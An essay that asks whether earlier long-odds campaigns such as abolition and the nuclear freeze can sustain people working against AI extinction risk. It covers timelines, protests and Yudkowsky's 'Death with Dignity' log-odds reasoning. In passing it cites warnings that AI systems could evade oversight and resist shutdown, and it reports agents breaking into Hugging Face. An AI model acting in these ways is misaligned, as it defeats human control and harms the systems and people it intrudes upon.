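# How AI risk differs from earlier moral campaigns against long odds, and what that means for endurance

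## What is being compared

In this report, AI risk means the risk that advanced artificial intelligence kills humanity or permanently takes control from it. Some people who study the subject expect that outcome, and many more think it likely enough to spend their careers trying to prevent it. When they lose heart, others remind them that abolitionists, suffragists and dissidents also faced terrible odds, kept going, and in several cases won. How much this can comfort them depends on what sustained the earlier campaigners and whether the same things can sustain people worried about AI.

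### AI risk, alignment and timelines

Most of the worry is about loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) says people could lose control of AI systems that learn to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. The report drew on more than 100 experts, under a mandate from the governments that met at the AI summit in Bletchley, England. It also cautions that experts differ widely on how likely loss of control is, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*.

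A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Across 1,321 replies, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these results with the estimates of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. That audience averaged 50.5% before the event began, but people who attend such an event are not a random sample. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, a figure quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Nobody has a track record of forecasting this kind of event, so the estimates are best read as reports of how worried people are.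 Hundreds of experts and public figures have expressed the same worry by signing the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war.

Alignment is the technical work of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. It is hard partly because engineers train modern systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and then have to find out what the systems learned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) splits the development of trustworthy systems into specification (defining the system's purpose), design and implementation, and verification (assessing whether it works as specified). A developer can fail at any of these stages, by specifying the wrong goal, by specifying the right one but building a system that pursues something else, or by running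 a test that a capable system can pass without having the goal.

Timelines are forecasts of when AI will become capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. In practice forecasters put a date on some milestone along the way, and the date depends heavily on which milestone they choose. In the 2023 survey the median researcher gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly AI that can do most human jobs, by 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier. When the question asked about full automation of labour instead, the median date was more than 69 years later, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

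Some recent forecasts are far shorter. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). By this they mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. In September, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). By November he thought a takeover was possible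 within six to twelve months (Mowshowitz, *Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026).

Others think this is an overreaction. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, which leaves open whether faster research leads to superhuman ability in everything else. He also distrusts informal polls in which Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up as high as twelvefold. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would sooner fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models, and he doubts its researchers would agree to that. The dates are in dispute, but many of the people this comparison is meant to encourage are planning around a timeline of a few years.

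### Who works on the problem

Most of the work has happened out of public view. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes an "inside game" in which worried people take jobs at the leading AI companies, in government, or at think tanks that lobby for caution. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, is one example. He puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, a level he called "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

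Campaigners outside the companies are often suspicious of this arrangement. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, told Transformer that some colleagues sort the companies into good guys and bad guys when all of them are in the same "race to the bottom". The usual term for this is race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to continue because its rivals will continue even if it stops.

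The street campaign over AI risk is new and mostly small. About two dozen people came to a "Stop the AI Race" rally in San Francisco in September 2026 (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). PauseAI drew around 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November, and hundreds marched through London on 5 December (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, says one reason for the low turnouts is that people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". A few campaigners have gone much further. Michael Trazzi, for example, spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, modelled on Gandhi's fasts.

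Larger organisations have begun to join. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the organisers' page for an American protest on 20 October 2026, lists the Women's March and National Nurses United among the partners. Organisations of teachers, actors and Christian leaders have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Not everyone in these coalitions is motivated by the risk of extinction. The London marchers, for instance, also objected to the spread of data centres.

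### Five earlier campaigns

A moral campaign is an organised effort to end a grave wrong or danger. It is long-odds if its members had good reason at the time to expect failure, whether or not it later succeeded.

Work on AI risk does not always meet that definition. Someone who accepts the median researcher's estimate of 5% thinks humanity will very probably be fine, and does not especially need the abolitionists' example. The comparison applies to people whose estimate is much higher, or who are working for something they think is unlikely, such as an international halt.

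The five cases below recur through the comparison. Their dates are approximate, since movements rarely start or stop in a single year.

| Campaign | Aim | Years | Opponent | Could another attempt follow a defeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British abolition | End the British slave trade, then slavery in the empire | 1787–1833 | Slave traders, Caribbean planters and their allies in Parliament | Yes. Supporters could bring a new bill |
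| American women's suffrage | Votes for women | 1848–1920 | Legislators, male voters and anti-suffrage organisations | Yes, in another state or another Congress |
| Soviet dissidents | Make the state respect the rights in its own laws | 1965 to the late 1980s | The Communist Party and the KGB | Yes for the cause, often not for the person in prison |
| AIDS treatment activism (United States) | Effective drugs, and faster access to them | 1987–1996 | A virus, along with slow agencies, drug companies and an indifferent government | Yes for research, no for patients who died waiting |
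| Nuclear freeze (United States) | A joint American and Soviet halt to testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons | 1980 to the mid-1980s | The Reagan administration and the arms race itself | Yes after a lost vote, no after a nuclear war |

### Eight sources of endurance

A source of endurance is a belief, feeling, relationship or practice that kept people working without visible success. Eight of them matter for the comparison:

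- Expected eventual victory is the conviction that the cause will win in the end, whatever happens this year. Susan B. Anthony told a suffrage gathering in 1906 that failure was impossible. She died a month later, fourteen years before American women won the vote nationally.
- Handing the work to the next generation makes it bearable not to finish. Elizabeth Cady Stanton, who helped to organise the women's rights convention at Seneca Falls in 1848, died in 1902. Her daughter, Harriot Stanton Blatch, founded a new suffrage league in New York five years later.
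- Small wins are partial results that show the effort is having some effect. In 1806, a year before it banned the slave trade outright, Parliament passed the Foreign Slave Trade Act, which stopped British traders from supplying the colonies of foreign powers.
- Anger at wrongdoers needs what sociologists call an injustice frame, an account of a harm as a wrong done by identifiable people. ACT UP, the AIDS activist group that began in New York in 1987, described its members as "united in anger".
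- The judgement of posterity is the hope of vindication by later generations, who inherit, remember and judge what people did. In 1831 the American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison wrote in the first issue of his newspaper that posterity would testify he was right.
- Comradeship is loyalty and affection among the people doing the work. Nine of the twelve founders of the British abolition committee were Quakers, who already shared a faith and a web of local meetings.
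- Personal integrity means acting in a way one can live with, whatever the result. Larisa Bogoraz, on trial in Moscow for a 1968 protest against the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, told the court that for her to stay silent would have been to lie.
- Absorption in the work is interest in the task itself, which leaves less attention for the odds. Thomas Clarkson, another founder of the abolition committee, spent years riding between ports to question sailors and collect shackles as evidence.

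These instances show that the sources existed, but they are weak evidence of how much each one mattered. Most campaigners drew on several at once, and a speech to supporters or a statement in court does not reliably show what got somebody through an ordinary bad week. Anthony may have believed that failure was impossible, or she may have thought her audience needed to hear it.

### Winning and carrying on

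People who draw lessons from past movements often conflate what makes a campaign succeed with what keeps its members going. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) addresses the first question. It examines what led the British government to abolish the slave trade and then slavery, and draws strategic advice for campaigners against animal farming. For example, it recommends a major legislative campaign for a goal more acceptable to the public than ending the whole industry, just as banning the slave trade was more acceptable than abolishing slavery. This advice is useful for planning a campaign, but it does not explain how campaigners keep going through ten years in which no legislation passes.

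A campaigner's endurance can differ from the campaign's success. Clarkson's health gave way in 1794 and he withdrew for about a decade. The campaign continued without him and won its ban on the slave trade in 1807, after he had come back. Stanton and Anthony campaigned for women's suffrage for half a century, but neither lived to vote legally in a national election.

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, moved between the two questions when he talked to Transformer about abolition. He said the abolitionists changed the public's mind very quickly, and that this "should be a hopeful lesson for us". Whether AI campaigners can expect the same success depends on how alike the two situations are, but they only need to believe the story for it to keep them going, at least until events contradict it. Transformer points out that the ban on the slave trade came two decades after the committee was founded,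 and that full abolition of slavery took about three more decades. Anyone who expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, within a few years would find that far too slow.

Efficacy, the belief that you or your group can change the outcome, links the two questions. Visible progress strengthens that belief, and people who hold it are more likely to stay. Small wins can therefore help on both counts. Anthis and Anthis conclude that modest reforms tend to build momentum rather than complacency, at least when campaigners present them as steps towards ending the whole institution and don't oversell what they do for the victims, and when the industry fails to carry them out fully.

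Most of the campaigns people remember succeeded, and Anthis and Anthis say they studied British antislavery as a well-documented success. Equally stubborn campaigners who lost are mostly forgotten, so we cannot tell from the remembered campaigns how often persistence works.

Good strategy and staying power also sometimes conflict. Anthis and Anthis advise campaigners not to demonise people in the industry they oppose, but to treat them as unfortunate people who made a bad investment and to blame society as a whole. That may well win over more legislators. But a campaign that sincerely adopted this view would have less use for anger at wrongdoers, and its members would need something else to keep them going.

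## The case that earlier campaigns are a good model

People who take heart from earlier campaigns mostly accept that AI is a new kind of technology, but they argue that outsiders have made powerful institutions stop doing something dangerous before and can do it again. The journalist Garrison Lovely makes this case in *Freeze AI!* (2026). He calls AI companies' attempt to replace people with machines the "Obsoleting Project" and says that stopping it "doesn't require us to reinvent the wheel".

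Earlier campaigns are an appealing model partly because halting AI development does not require a technical breakthrough. The people who marched against nuclear weapons in 1982 wanted two governments to stop testing and building bombs. Both governments already knew how to do that, and nobody had to work out how to survive a nuclear war first. If AI developers stopped, or governments made them stop, alignment researchers would get more time, however far they were from a solution.

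A precedent can also help with morale. In his book *Obsolete*, Lovely gives three reasons why people let the companies carry on: they don't know what is happening, they don't believe it will work, or they don't think anyone can stop it. A good historical example is evidence against the third belief, and Lovely uses the nuclear freeze.

### The nuclear freeze

The freeze movement grew out of several older ones. Evangelista (2026) writes in *Dr Strangelove Lives On* that in the late 1970s, veterans of the civil rights and anti-Vietnam War movements joined forces with "Ban the Bomb" activists from the 1950s and more recent critics of nuclear power. He places the turning point late in Jimmy Carter's presidency. In December 1979 NATO decided to put new Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe, and later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Carter then reinstated draft registration.

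In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published a four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and their delivery vehicles. Earlier campaigns had often opposed a single weapon, and Forsberg thought most of the public avoided these because they involved technical arguments and asked one side to act alone. A freeze was easy to explain and applied to both sides, and she predicted it would attract "overwhelming popular support".

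The freeze first went to voters that November, in three state Senate districts in western Massachusetts. Randy Kehler, who had resisted the Vietnam draft, and other peace activists had put the proposition on the ballot. It won 59% of the vote in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. Lovely treats this as an early sign that the idea could win support from both parties' voters.

Reagan's administration then helped the movement without meaning to. One defence official said the country could recover from an all-out nuclear war in two to four years, and that everybody would make it given "enough shovels to go around". On 12 June 1982 an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York, then the largest protest in American history. That autumn freeze measures passed in nine of the ten states that voted on them, failing only in Arizona. Lovely says the votes covered about a third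 of the American electorate, making them the country's largest single-issue referendum up to that time.

The broad coalition included retired admirals, Hollywood celebrities, labour unions and people who mainly wanted a balanced budget. Lovely draws here on the historian Henry Maar, who thinks religious groups were the most important backers and calls the Catholic bishops the movement's "moral backbone". Maar also argues that the movement's simple demand opened up a debate that men with technical degrees had long dominated.

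### What the freeze changed

The campaign never got its freeze. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. That resolution only called on the president to negotiate, and later that month the House approved money for the MX, a new intercontinental missile with ten warheads. The Senate voted down a freeze that autumn. NATO's new missiles began arriving in Europe in November 1983, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads kept growing until 1986.

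Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986 and agreed in principle on deep cuts in nuclear weapons. In December 1987 they signed a treaty eliminating all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, including the Pershing IIs whose planned deployment had helped to start the movement. A treaty cutting long-range weapons followed in 1991. The United States held its last nuclear test in 1992, so Forsberg eventually saw an American halt to testing, one of the three things she had asked for.

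Historians disagree about how much of this the campaign caused. Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the disarmament movement, gives the campaign a lot of credit. Reagan changed his language while the movement was growing, and by April 1982 he was saying that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Robert McFarlane, who became his national security adviser, later recalled that the White House had seen the freeze campaign as a real threat to its weapons programme and to its chances in the 1984 election.

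Krepon (2014), in *Reagan, Gorbachev and Reykjavik (II)*, emphasizes the two leaders. He writes that Reagan did more damage to nuclear orthodoxy than all previous presidents combined, and that Gorbachev used deep cuts to kill off the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for defences against missiles, after Soviet academicians persuaded him that this would work. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (Physics Today, 2026), a firsthand account by three physicists of disarmament efforts in the 1980s and 1990s, gives scientists more of the credit. People who took part in an effort, whether as marchers or physicists, tend to think it mattered.

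These accounts overlap more than they conflict. Krepon says that Democrats in Congress had already hamstrung the missile defence programme, politically and financially, before Reykjavik, and the freeze campaign could reach members of Congress. I think crediting the marchers with the treaty would overstate their role. They probably made it politically damaging for Reagan to look uninterested in arms control, but a deal still required a Soviet leader who wanted one, and American campaigns did not bring Gorbachev to power in 1985.

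The campaign's effect was also hard to judge from inside. By the time of the 1987 treaty, the freeze organisation had lost most of its momentum and merged with an older group, SANE. Someone who gave up in 1984 would have had good reason to think the campaign had failed.

### The demand to freeze AI

Irreplaceable, which organised the 20 October walkout, has borrowed the name and story of the nuclear freeze campaign. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national labour unions founded the group, which launched in August, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Irreplaceable told supporters that experts called the nuclear freeze naive, a million people filled Central Park, and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". This account leaves out Gorbachev and the five years between the rally and that step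 back. The organisers also wrote that people "walked out in 1982", but the rally took place on a Saturday, 12 June.

Activists rallied across 50 American cities and college campuses on the day, but the gatherings reporters described were small. KQED counted about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, with signs such as "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Dozens of students joined at SUNY Purchase, a public college north of New York City. In News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026), the Purchase students talked about entry-level jobs and classmates who can no longer write a basic essay. A student at Fordham University called AI dangerous and unregulated.

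Turnout at AI protests has grown over the year from a low base. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a London march of around 300 people in February as the largest protest ever held purely about the risks of AI. Nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco the next month, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). PauseAI's rally of about 1,000 in November was therefore a record or close to one, and about a thousandth of the size of the 1982 Central Park march. The comparison uses 1982 because Irreplaceable chose that year, but it is slightly unfair, since the nuclear campaign had already been running for two years and could draw on thirty years of peace activism.

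The AI demand is also less clear than Forsberg's, which listed the activities that both countries should stop. The San Francisco marchers came closest to this, with a demand built around all the leading labs pausing at the same time. Irreplaceable's slogan is "Freeze AI Now", but its *Our Plan* describes a campaign more like an ordinary legislative one. The group wants to build its base in 2026, agree a shared agenda with unions, parents and churches in 2027, and press every politician in 2028 to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown". A new president and Congress would pass a law in 2029, with binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. Anyone who accepts the forecasts that superhuman AI researchers will arrive in 2027 would expect those rules to come too late.

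This schedule suits the coalition's other causes better. A law passed in 2029 could still help a union worried about layoffs or a town worried about its water supply. The broad membership that strengthened the nuclear freeze may be a weakness here if most members don't share the deadline of the people most afraid of extinction.

### Whether the freeze deserves copying

On 30 November Semafor reported that a group seeking to freeze AI development was launching a new campaign. The next day Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, mocked the choice of the nuclear freeze movement as a model. He cited the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

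Conservatives who insulted the nuclear freeze campaign in the 1980s also had a specific complaint. The Soviet Union had already deployed SS-20 missiles that could hit Western Europe, and NATO had no equivalent missiles on the ground. On this reading, the campaign's defeat made the 1987 treaty possible, because a freeze in 1982 would have left the SS-20s in place and stopped the American deployment that NATO later traded away for their removal.

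The same worry applies to AI. If the United States stopped alone, it would give up its lead and whatever bargaining power comes with it. If everyone stopped together, China would have to accept second place, much as NATO would have had to accept the SS-20s under a freeze in 1982.

Forsberg's defenders can easily answer the first half of this objection, because she never asked the United States to stop alone. They can answer the second half by pointing out that campaigners rarely get the exact policy they ask for but can still change what governments do, even when that policy is a mistake. Even if Krauthammer was right that a freeze in 1982 would have been a bad deal, public pressure could still have pushed Reagan towards negotiations, where he got a better one.

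I find it hard to see how Rothman's side could rule that out, given McFarlane's recollections. But while the reply can comfort people who want tighter rules on AI and would be happy with a campaign that moves policy part of the way, it gives less comfort to those who think only a complete halt will prevent catastrophe, because the nuclear campaign didn't get one.

### Elmore's abolition analogy

Campaigners sometimes use abolition as a reproach. In *EAs would mostly not have been abolitionists*, Elmore (2025) imagines an argument in 1858 on the online forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. An abolitionist asks a forum member to oppose a slave-owning uncle. The member replies that the uncle is family, that running a plantation is the job they trained for, and that they might have helped if the abolitionist had been more polite. Many people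 in AI safety came from effective altruism, and Elmore is criticizing those who hope to make AI safe by working with the companies that build it.

Forum readers voted the post down to a score of −23. A reply by Jesse Gainsburg, who focuses on animal welfare, reached +48. Gainsburg is willing to compare factory farming with slavery, but thought the post's comparison failed because slavery was "much realer and more tangible", whereas artificial general intelligence is "hardly a surefire thing".

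Elmore replied that she doubted a tangible harm would have moved many effective altruists, since plenty of them neither give up meat nor donate to animal charities. She also pointed out that people who work within the system on AI safety generally say they do believe the risk is that serious.

Others in the thread thought she had chosen the wrong standard. Eric Neyman said an abolitionist is simply someone who opposes slavery, and that most effective altruists would have qualified. Giving up slave-made goods was a much higher standard that very few people met. Ben West cited the New York Manumission Society, an early anti-slavery group. More than half its members owned slaves, and a proposal that they free them on a fixed timetable failed. Elmore compared this to AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, and said neither cause should depend on "the whims of the guilty parties".

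Gainsburg's objection seems right about blame. Abolitionists could be wrong about tactics, but they knew slavery existed. Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 20% thinks it probably won't happen, and can't reasonably treat a colleague who puts it at 2% as the moral equivalent of a plantation manager.

Elmore's second answer still has force against people whose own estimates are high. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. A 10% chance of eight billion deaths is 800 million deaths in expectation, so for anyone who accepts his estimate, it matters little that the harm is a forecast.

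The nuclear freeze is the more helpful precedent for whether a forecast can keep a movement going. The million people in Central Park were protesting a war that had not happened. But they could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the warheads already existed. AI campaigners have to describe a disaster that has no past example, caused by systems that nobody has built yet.

### Whether the odds are still long

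All of this assumes that people worried about AI face long odds, which became less obvious during 2026. In June 2025, the research group Social Change Lab found no mass movement on AI. Its analysis, *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published in Waging Nonviolence, listed five things that movements need: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political openings. The group judged that people were more infatuated with AI than afraid of it, and that there had not yet been a trigger event.

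On 8 September 2026, a researcher called Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Other researchers had quit over safety without attracting much notice. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) thinks news of this resignation spread because outsiders had already started to worry. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had also announced a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

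Coxon did some planning. He gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before posting, and Lambert suspects that he asked advocacy groups to spread the word, which is normal practice. But Lambert doesn't think anyone expected the result. Lambert himself considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, and believes that people at the leading labs overrate how much AI will speed up its own development.

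Within a week the heads of both companies responded. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI listed losing control of the future to AI as one of two outcomes to avoid. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, described growing alarm inside the industry and a "struggle to turn warnings into action".

Many of their employees had taken a similar position earlier. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People who feel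 strongly are more likely to answer such surveys, so the true share could be lower. Even so, the early abolitionists had no comparable support in 1787 from people working in the slave trade.

The public was worried too. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither poll shows how much people would give up to prevent such a threat.

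Campaigners on the left and right tried to turn this into votes before the midterm elections in November. Guardrails Action warned candidates to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they refused to commit to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Humans First, a conservative-led group, also wants stronger guardrails. Its "America First" platform (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*) shows how the politics differ from 1982, when the nuclear freeze united its supporters behind one demand on both superpowers. Some of the new allies want to restrain AI at home and hold back foreign rivals as well.

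Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* concluded that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and that the industry's campaign groups did badly while pro-safety groups did well. Politicians have noticed. Within two weeks of the election, a Democratic group began working on how to answer voters' concerns about AI before the 2028 presidential election, according to 95.5 WSB's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026).

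### Public concern and binding limits

How long the odds are now depends on the goal. Campaigners who wanted the public to take the danger seriously have largely succeeded. A federal law with some force looks possible, and according to Transformer the midterms made one much more likely, though it would need President Trump's signature. A halt is much further off. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, but it has not become law, and an American law would not bind China.

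The federal government's effort that autumn was weaker. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to make its voluntary AI security framework public (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

The nuclear freeze campaign is an inspiration, but also a warning about this gap. Polls in 1983 put support for a freeze at around 70%, close to the share of Americans now worried about AI and human survival. The next year the Democratic presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, supported a freeze. Most people who agreed with him about nuclear weapons voted on other issues, and Reagan carried 49 states.

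## The case that AI risk is a different kind of struggle

After Mondale lost in November 1984, supporters of the nuclear freeze could still hope for a change, and about four months later the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted a deal. People who expect an AI catastrophe within a few years doubt they have time to wait for luck like that. The short deadline is only one reason to think the earlier campaigns offer them little comfort.

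### Four premises and a conclusion

Nobody seems to have published the full case against historical encouragement as a single argument. People have made its parts separately, and combined they look like this:

1. The deadline is short. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has studied the dangers of advanced AI for over two decades. Its staff would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.
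2. The problem is technical. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected researchers to fail to invent alignment techniques good enough to stop such systems from killing everyone, according to Lawfare. He wrote in 2022 that the problem was not primarily one of getting people to listen.
3. No oppressor will weaken with time. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, argues that everybody in the industry is replaceable. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, which he runs, the company would fire him and carry on.
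4. One failure ends everything. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to launching a space probe that no engineer can walk over to and fix.
5. Therefore, encouragement drawn from earlier campaigns is misplaced.

All four premises come from Yudkowsky or his institute, both among the most pessimistic in the field. Many others accept one or two of them. Someone could expect superhuman AI in 2027, for example, and still think developers will get several chances to correct their mistakes.

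Yudkowsky comes closest to joining the premises when he contrasts AI with ordinary activism. Campaigners who stop one coal-fired power station leave the world a little less warm a century later. Opponents of abortion who win a ban in their state can count the abortions they believe they prevented. In both cases, results grow roughly in proportion to effort. But if governments shut down 5% of AI research, he writes, the death toll would not fall by 5%, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on small wins to keep going. Yudkowsky does not conclude, however, that history has nothing to offer.

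### The missing step

Even if the four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The premises describe the situation campaigners face, but the conclusion is about what can keep them going. A difference between two struggles removes a source of endurance only if that source depended on the missing feature.

Earlier campaigners did need time to hand their work to the next generation. Elizabeth Cady Stanton's daughter Harriot, who carried on her suffrage work, was born in 1856, eight years after the Seneca Falls convention. If Congress had announced in 1848 that it would settle women's suffrage permanently in 1851, Stanton could not have taken comfort in the thought that her daughter would finish the job, because Harriot would not have been born by then. Anyone who expects the decisive events in AI to happen by 2028 is in much the same position.

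Comradeship, by contrast, does not depend on expecting a long campaign. If Parliament had given the Quakers on the British abolition committee three years to succeed or fail, they would have had the same friends, though the deadline might have strained some of these friendships and deepened others. An alignment researcher who likes her colleagues can likewise draw on their company whether she has three years left or thirty.

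The argument also needs the premise that everything that sustained earlier campaigners depended on at least one of the four missing features. This is a much bigger claim than any of the original four, and comradeship already looks like a counterexample. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that the differences remove enough of what kept earlier campaigners going to leave many people without much to rely on. Someone who has always got through bad weeks by thinking "we will win in the end" is in trouble if she loses that belief, even if the other seven sources are intact and she still likes her colleagues.

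### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky had this problem himself. On 1 April 2022 he published a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, announcing that MIRI had adopted a "Death with Dignity" strategy. He thought alignment research was nowhere near succeeding and that humanity would almost certainly die. He wrote that people find it hard to stay motivated in that situation, because doubling the chance of survival still leaves it at roughly 0%. He suggested that they stop aiming at survival, at least emotionally, and aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

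The post's date caused a lot of confusion. A colleague at MIRI later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that the title was a joke, and so was a closing answer claiming the whole post was a joke, but that Yudkowsky meant the rest. The colleague also denied that MIRI had given up or that it expected its researchers to think this way. Five of those researchers had answered a survey the year before, giving estimates of the risk from 66% to 98%.

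Yudkowsky defined dignity as an increase in the log odds of humanity's survival, so somebody who stopped trying would earn none. His use of "dying with dignity" was therefore close to the opposite of the ordinary one, which means accepting death. He thought that regretting the end of the world and fighting it to the last were both compatible with dignity, but that lying to oneself about the odds was not.

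*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains the reasoning as a choice between three ways of avoiding paralysis. People can change their psychology so that they can act despite bad odds, which would be ideal but rarely works. They can convince themselves that some plan is likely to succeed. Or they can change their goal to one they can advance. Yudkowsky preferred to change the goal because a false belief leads to other errors. Someone who convinces herself that a plan will work will also misjudge what AI systems can do, which other plans deserve money and how much time is left. A substitute goal can distort decisions too, but he expected it to do less damage.

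A commenter on that summary compared the idea to soldiers in a hopeless battle who don't come to believe in a miracle but resolve to fight to their last breath. The commenter gave no examples, and many soldiers have prayed for miracles. Like the soldiers in the comparison, Yudkowsky gave up one source of endurance, the expectation of eventual victory. He tried to recover another, small wins, by inventing a scale on which every useful piece of work counts as a win.

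### Working the numbers

If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p* divided by (1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, the log odds are measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the odds.

At a 1% chance of survival, the odds are 1 to 99 and the log odds are about −6.63 bits. At 2%, the odds are 2 to 98 and the log odds are about −5.61 bits, a gain of roughly 1.01 bits. Moving from 50%, where the log odds are zero, to 51% gains only 0.06 bits.

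| Chance of survival | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log odds (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 0.06 |
| 50% to 67% | 17 | 1.00 |

Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% therefore earns nearly eighteen times as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 51%. But with eight billion people alive, either change saves 80 million lives in expectation, so log odds are a bad measure of how much good somebody has done.

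Log odds are better than percentage points for sharing credit among people whose work builds on each other's. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1% and ten separate projects would each double the odds. The first raises the chance to 0.2%, while the tenth raises it from about 34% to about 51%. Measured in percentage points, the last project did more than 160 times as much as the first, but only because it came last. Measured in log odds, each project contributed one bit, regardless of order.

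That makes the scale attractive to people working at the bottom of the curve, where real progress is hard to see. It also tempts them to assume that the other nine projects are coming. Yudkowsky warned his readers against this assumption. He expected a handful of projects to earn a few bits between them, more bad news to follow, and then everyone to die.

### When log odds give the wrong answer

Some readers objected that log odds undervalue work that helps if the pessimist is wrong. Suppose someone is 90% confident in a gloomy model on which humanity has a 1% chance of survival, and 10% confident that the chance is closer to 50%. She can choose between a project that doubles the odds of survival only if the gloomy model is right and one that doubles them only if it is wrong. Averaged over the two models, the first gains about nine times as many bits, so she would choose it if she went by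 log odds. But it adds only 0.9 percentage points to the overall chance of survival and the second adds about 1.7, so she should choose the second.

She can avoid the mistake by combining the two models into a single overall chance of survival, which comes to 5.9%, before taking the log odds. The second project then ranks higher. Log odds always rise when probability rises, so both measures rank projects the same way when applied to a single overall probability. A pessimist risks judging every project by the model she believes most.

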